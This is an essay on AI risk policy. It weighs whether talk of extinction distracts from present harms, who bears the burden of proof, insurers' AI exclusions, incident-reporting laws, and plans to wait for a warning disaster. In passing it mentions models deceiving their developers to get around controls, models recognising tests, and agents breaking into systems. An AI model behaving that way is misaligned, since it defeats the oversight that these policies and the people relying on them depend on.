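The fourth argument became prominent again in September 2026, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in AI development. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an article for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) replies that talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She points out that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argues that predictions of disaster bring the companies publicity and impress investors.

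According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru says that technology leaders market faulty systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobby to regulate themselves, so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

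A warning can be true even if the person giving it benefits from it. A locksmith, for example, profits from fear of burglary, but burglaries still happen. His interest is a reason to check his figures, and to be suspicious if the only remedy he recommends is his own locks.

Swoboda and colleagues set the distraction argument out formally, in a paper that appeared in 2025 and in a journal issue dated March 2026. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would be a distraction:

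| Claimed effect | Does it occur? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler cause | Not necessarily |
| Executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation | Partly, but academics and others also take part | Their existing power is a likelier cause | It could |
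| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other tactics | Somewhat, if they play down present harms |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | Mostly not | The evidence suggests not | In principle |

They also doubt the second premise, because concern about one danger from AI may increase concern about others. They accept that some distraction is possible but conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. That affiliation is relevant, but it doesn't refute their reasoning, just as the companies' profits don't refute the warnings.

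The assessment is fair to the argument as critics state it, but they could defend a weaker version. One large effect would be enough, without the other three. They also don't need to show that talk of extinction gave executives their power. Lennard's complaint is that powerful people use such talk, and this could be true even if they were just as powerful before it began.

Events have also strengthened parts of the first premise. The September warnings are much better evidence that companies draw attention to future risks than anything available in 2025. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives then joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards. This fits Gebru's account well, but it does not show that the companies would have faced binding rules on present harms if nobody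 had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that the tactic would be risky, because frightened voters and politicians may demand more regulation.

### What people worry about after reading the headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on individual readers. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American.

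Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that their tone would be the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

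If the distraction argument is right about readers, those who saw the existential headlines should have rated immediate harms as less serious. The table shows the effects of those headlines. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
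| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, three or four would probably pass the usual 5% test by chance.

Only the drop of 0.42 points supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could well be due to chance. Participants also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

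This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But a person can worry about both present harms and catastrophe, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. The participants also answered soon after reading five headlines, so the experiments cannot show what years of such coverage would do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that the results count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

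Researchers could test those questions more directly by giving officials different briefings and then asking them to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of risk. To study newsrooms, they could use Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, which few editors can have expected. If coverage of deepfakes, fraud and automated decisions fell relative to other technology stories in the following weeks, that would be evidence of displacement.

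### Money, laws and searches

Funding for work on AI's present harms did not collapse when the risk of extinction from AI became a popular subject in the spring of 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, and in October 2025 a similar coalition promised $500 million over five years.

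Google searches from 2022 and 2023 are harder to interpret. In a statistical model of searches for 14 subjects related to present harms, searches for copyright and AI ethics fell slightly when interest in existential risk rose, while searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League increased. The other ten showed no clear change. The two increases may have occurred because journalists covering warnings about existential risk wanted a critic to quote. The model assumes that no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search, which is doubtful in a period with so much AI news.

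The legal evidence that Swoboda and colleagues cite is out of date. They mention President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, and Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of a Californian bill on catastrophic risk. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, that September. But in May 2025 Trump also signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law that requires companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Lawmakers evidently could address both present harms and catastrophic risk in the same year.

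The clearest example of present harms losing space on an agenda is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said other forums were better suited to harms such as discrimination. That division of work is reasonable if those forums have comparable influence.

None of this evidence shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Interest in every aspect of AI grew after ChatGPT came out, so funding for present harms might have risen anyway. If it doubled but would otherwise have tripled, the talk of extinction was still a distraction. The evidence makes a severe loss of attention and money unlikely, but a moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed.

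### Measures that serve both aims

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asks why we shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and the connections between them. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that extreme positions on superintelligence weaken AI governance, but it too takes long-term risks seriously. Several measures could appeal to people worried about either kind of risk.

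Incident reporting is the simplest example. If companies had to report serious harms promptly, regulators would hear sooner about both a chatbot that reinforces delusions and an agent that breaks into a government website. The same staff could run the system for both, but they would need different experts to judge each kind of report.

Outside audits work similarly. An auditor with access to a company's records could check both whether its model discriminates against job applicants and whether its monitors actually watch its agents. The tests would have little in common, since a model can treat applicants fairly and still help someone make a weapon.

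Security also protects users and the wider public. Better control of passwords and access makes it harder for criminals to steal private conversations, for a foreign government to steal a dangerous model, and for an AI agent to get into systems it shouldn't.

Liability, which Gebru emphasises, is better suited to present harms than to catastrophes. A company that has to compensate victims has a reason to prevent the next injury. But it can't pay more than it has, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is at most $100 million, so liability alone gives it only a tenth of the incentive it should have. Compulsory insurance would reduce this gap for large disasters, though not for the very largest.

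Some critics conclude that we don't need separate work on extreme scenarios. In the version of this argument that Swoboda and colleagues examine, AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as recklessness and greed, which we already have good reasons to restrain. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. For example, a regulator that has dealt only with unfair loan decisions might not think to ask who can switch off a company's internal monitoring.

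### Where the two aims conflict

Rules that apply only to the largest models are a source of conflict. SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. This threshold is sensible if the danger comes from new capabilities, but it leaves out many systems that harm people today. Robodebt's averaging could have run on a spreadsheet, and a small model can make a sexual deepfake. Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, saying that it overlooked smaller, specialised models.

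Rules based only on how people use AI have the opposite weakness. A law on hiring, lending and welfare decisions would protect many people, but it might not apply to a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research. Lawmakers can write both kinds of rule, as the European Union did in its AI Act of 2024. But each kind needs drafting, negotiation and trained inspectors, and a committee has to divide its time between them.

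Research money is limited too. A foundation with $10 million might pay for a large trial of suicide-prevention safeguards or for several years of work on detecting deception in AI models. Swoboda and colleagues mention a similar choice in technical work, where removing prejudice and abuse from training data might be a priority for reducing present harms but do nothing to stop an AI from pursuing the wrong goals.

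The two aims sometimes conflict. If a company publishes a model in full, outside researchers can examine it for bias, and small firms depend less on a few large ones. But anyone can then remove the model's safeguards, and the company cannot recall it if it proves dangerous. People who worry mainly about corporate power may therefore want more models published than people who worry mainly about engineered diseases do.

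### If a catastrophe had already happened

We can test which of the four arguments depend on the absence of a past AI catastrophe by supposing that a pathogen designed with AI had killed 100,000 people in 2025.

If an AI-assisted attack had already caused a pandemic, the victims of Robodebt would have the same claim to repayment. A company could test a safeguard against suicide just as easily, and would still struggle to measure whether it had made the next pandemic less likely. AI companies might exploit fear of another attack to win favourable rules, as Gebru says they exploit fear of superintelligence now, though it would be harder to call the danger a distraction.

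Of the arguments for putting present harms first, only the claim that catastrophe is conjecture would have to change much. It would fail for engineered diseases but could still hold for extinction by a rogue AI, which would still be unprecedented. People who put present harms first because they can measure the results, or because they owe something to the victims, can therefore accept that four years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence about how serious AI risk is.

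## Acting before there is a record

In September 1960 an American company asked the Food and Drug Administration to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Nobody had yet linked the drug to birth defects. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, refused because the company had not given her enough evidence that the drug was safe. Thalidomide went on to harm more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but few of them were in the United States.

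American law put the burden of proof on the drug company, which has to show that a drug is safe before selling it. For most other products, including AI models, a company can sell first, and anyone who wants to stop it has to show harm. A clean record is therefore enough to keep an AI model on sale, but a drug company still has to prove safety. Demanding that proof can also lead to deaths by delaying useful treatments. American regulators did not approve beta blockers for high blood pressure until 1976, years after British doctors had begun to prescribe them.

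### Who has to make the case

In an interview linked from *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that people who warn of extinction need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state against an uncertain risk. He has also asked them for a mathematical model of the risk, as *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* records. Such a model would make their assumptions easier to check, but it would still need probabilities that nobody has measured.

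More recently Cowen has asked people worried about AI for predictions that others could invest in. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. But Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that the investment advice they gave him was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and that it paid off well. This supports their view that AI would become powerful, though not their view that it is dangerous.

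Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, put the burden on sceptics to explain how humanity will survive. The four possible explanations they consider are technical limits, a ban, AI with compatible goals, and reliable human control. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5^4, or about 6%. To get that chance below 0.1%, a sceptic would have to be about 82% sure of each.

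But a sceptic could list ten things that must all go wrong before AI destroys humanity, give each a 50% chance, and arrive at 0.1%. The result depends heavily on whether we list ways to survive or steps to disaster, and on how many we list.

It makes more sense for the burden of proof to depend on what is being proposed. Courts demand more proof to imprison someone than to make them repay a debt, because a wrongful imprisonment does more harm. Similarly, a worldwide ban on training large models needs much stronger evidence than a duty to report accidents.

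### From "we cannot know" to "it will be fine"

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) points out that nobody foresaw the effects of printing when it began, and argues that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely.

Scott Alexander replies in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. We would have no past cases to go on. We could think of a hundred reasons for the visit, most of them harmless, but it would be foolish to conclude that the chance of an attack was only 1%.

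Cowen does not quite commit this fallacy. He argues that the world is about to become turbulent with or without AI, that AI could bring immense benefits, and that if America holds back, China may build it instead. These reasons for accepting a risk don't require the risk to be zero, and he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. But he also forecasts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, and a radical agnostic has no more right to that forecast than to one of doom. Many unlikely routes to extinction could also add up to a serious risk.

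Alexander makes a mistake of his own when he says that being totally uncertain about a statement means giving it a 50% probability. If we are totally uncertain whether AI will kill everyone, make everyone rich or change very little, we can't give all three a 50% chance. Ignorance alone doesn't justify a high or a low estimate, and his 33% estimate for extinction comes from thinking about AI in particular.

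### When waiting is worth its price

A government with only weak evidence can make the mistake of imposing costly rules against a danger that does not exist, or of waiting until the harm is irreversible.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. If it is, it will eventually do $500 billion of damage unless the government adopts a rule costing $20 billion. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $50 billion, so adopting the rule is better. But suppose a one-year study could establish whether the danger is real. The government would then need the rule in only one case out of ten, at an expected cost of $2 billion. The damage might come during the study, however. If a real danger has a 10% chance of striking in that year, this adds 0.1 × 0.1 × $500 billion, or $5 billion. Waiting would therefore have an expected cost of $7 billion, compared with $20 billion for acting at once. Acting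 at once would be better only if a real danger had more than a 36% chance of striking during the study.

Now suppose there is no study, and the government just waits a year to see whether a disaster happens. If none does, the probability that the danger is real falls only from 10% to about 9%. The government should still adopt the rule, and it will have accepted an expected loss of $5 billion while learning almost nothing. Waiting is worthwhile when it produces information that could change the decision, but a year without a disaster often doesn't provide that information.

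The two mistakes also differ in how easily people can correct them. A parliament can repeal a bad rule, although agencies and companies that benefit from it may resist, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. The difference is less clear for smaller disasters, because when a rule delays a useful technology, the deaths of patients who needed it are also permanent.

### Why the evidence comes late

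The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to emerge. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. By design, the report makes no policy recommendations.

Evidence about AI risk arrives late partly because tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave in real use, and models have become better at recognising tests. Competition also gives companies a reason to release a model instead of spending more time testing it. But some of the missing evidence already exists inside AI companies, which know what safety problems arose during development and have models more capable than the public ones. More years of ordinary use will not make this evidence public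 unless companies choose to share it or governments require them to.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm could be severe. It proposes working on some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. This assumes that safety research will speed up enough to foresee the deferred risks in time, which has become harder to rely on since METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

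### Rules that produce evidence

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments make major policy commitments. They wanted more research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do without it. That standard is a good one for rules with serious drawbacks. For example, a ban on models that answer questions about viruses would slow medical research, and it would protect nobody if the same answers were already in textbooks.

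*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some dangers, because researchers learn most about harms that are easy to measure and have happened before, and because companies decide what to disclose. The paper also compares today's demands for evidence with earlier ones, such as when a cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence".

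The tobacco case shows that an industry can use such demands to delay rules that people need. But Casper and his colleagues chose their examples from warnings that turned out to be right. Someone who chose only false alarms could use them to argue for higher standards of evidence.

Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by making them register large models, assess risks and report incidents. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules now. Without process rules, companies may even avoid looking for dangers, because lawyers warn them that an opponent in court could use a written record of a known danger against them.

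Process rules can be burdensome too. Registering a model takes little effort, but a thorough outside assessment could take skilled people months. Still, the two sides agree on a good deal. Bommasani and his co-authors also want companies to disclose more about their safety practices, governments to collect reports of harm, and the law to protect independent researchers who test models in good faith.

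California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has in effect followed this distinction. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish and report information.

### Insurers without a loss history

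Insurers also have to make decisions about AI without a long record, and many are preparing to limit the risk they take on. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, one of them removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a business's general liability policy. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, reports that the insurer Berkley has written its own "absolute" AI exclusion, although cyber or property policies may still cover some losses.

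How many customers this affects is not yet clear. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were filing exclusions with regulators, but that their use might not be known until policies came up for renewal. Seven insurers account for over 60% of the filings, according to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

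Agent Liability EU's *AI Policy Exclusions* gives three reasons: insurers had no loss data to set prices with, liability for harm caused by AI was legally unsettled, and insurers could not tell whether many customers might claim at once. A clean record can be very misleading if they could. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of AI. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about 100 claims a year and rarely more than 130. If all the customers rely on the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Ten years without a claim would be practically impossible in the first case but would have a 90% chance in the second, the same as with a single customer, so the clean record of all 10,000 would provide no more evidence than the record of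 one.

The exclusions show that insurers, who have money at stake, don't treat a lack of past losses as proof of safety. But insurers can want these exclusions without expecting a catastrophe, because they also worry about ordinary claims, such as those over biased decisions about health care, and refusing a risk costs them only the premium.

Exclusions could also keep the record short, because an insurer that pays no AI claims learns little about AI losses. *ISO Makes AI Excludable* describes other insurers that sell narrow AI cover under close controls. Those insurers will learn more, especially if their customers keep logs of which system failed and why.

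### Reporting before a disaster

Incident-reporting laws can build a record before a catastrophe happens. SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, but it also requires developers to report some events in which nobody was hurt. For example, they must report when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

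The European Union's AI Act sets a much lower threshold for harm. A single death can be a serious incident, as can a breach of fundamental rights or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies that sign the Act's code of practice have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death.

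People can learn faster from events that happen more often. Suppose developers reported 40 serious incidents one year and 20 the next, with the same amount of use. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, there would be only about a 1% chance of so large a change. A government that counted only catastrophes would probably have seen none in either year. The fall might still mean that developers had become worse at noticing incidents or less willing to report them. It would also provide little evidence about catastrophes with different causes, as the oil industry's injury rates showed.

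Incident reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to a visible response. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that organisations define and categorise incidents differently and lack robust ways of monitoring them, so their figures can be hard to combine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers the new reporting systems too recent to judge.

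### Waiting for a warning disaster

A government could instead do little now and plan to act firmly after the first serious AI disaster. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, published by Axios on 9 October, Curi (2026) reported that many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. According to the article, top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately preparing for a public and political backlash, which they thought was most likely to follow a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet access or even power and water.

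OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios, but these "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

The insiders gave no probabilities and did not define a major event, so their forecast will be hard to score in October 2027. They may know about dangers that the public can't see, but the article is better evidence of what the companies are preparing for than of what will happen.

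It is also unclear whether a disaster would make people stop building more powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues suggest using AI accidents to win a ban on more powerful systems, but they see three obstacles. People would have to agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, many companies and governments would still have strong reasons to build it, and no country could end the race by itself. The ban would also have to last thousands of years, far longer than public anger over one accident. Curi mentions more immediate problems. Slowing AI investment could hurt a fragile economy, and nobody can recall the models people have already downloaded. But a Democratic aide told her that the parties had cooperated during Covid-19 and the 2008 financial crisis.

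Even when a disaster leads to a law, the law may address a different problem. In 1962 the thalidomide scandal helped Congress pass a drug bill that had grown out of hearings on high prices. The law is best known for making companies prove that their drugs work, but the problem with thalidomide was its safety, not whether it worked as a sedative. Lawmakers in a hurry tend to use proposals that already exist. According to Curi, AI companies want to shape the measures that American leaders will turn to after a first catastrophe.

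People could also draw the wrong lesson from a first AI disaster. If a criminal used a model to shut down a power grid, governments might require AI companies to check who their customers are, but those checks wouldn't stop a model from deceiving its own developer. If the attackers destroyed the evidence, as Binance says its attackers did, investigators might never establish how much AI contributed. And if engineers restored the power within a day, many people would take the episode as proof that society can cope.

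The plan therefore depends on several things going right. In the earlier example of gradual progress, a moderate disaster had a 36% chance of coming before a huge one became possible. Suppose governments then had a 50% chance of acting firmly, and a 50% chance of acting against the right danger if they did. The plan would have only a 9% chance of working. If AI progressed twice as fast, the chance would be 5%. Even if the plan worked, the first disaster would already have harmed people.

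Governments can avoid some of this by deciding in advance what evidence would make them act. Several AI developers have made "if-then commitments", which set out what they will do if a model reaches a certain capability. A law could work the same way. If outside testers found that a model could take over a realistic copy of a power company's control system, its developer would have to withhold it until its safeguards passed a further test. People who disagree about whether a model will ever do this could still agree on the rule. The trigger would have to be very specific, because METR could not say for certain whether Anthropic's models had crossed even a written threshold.
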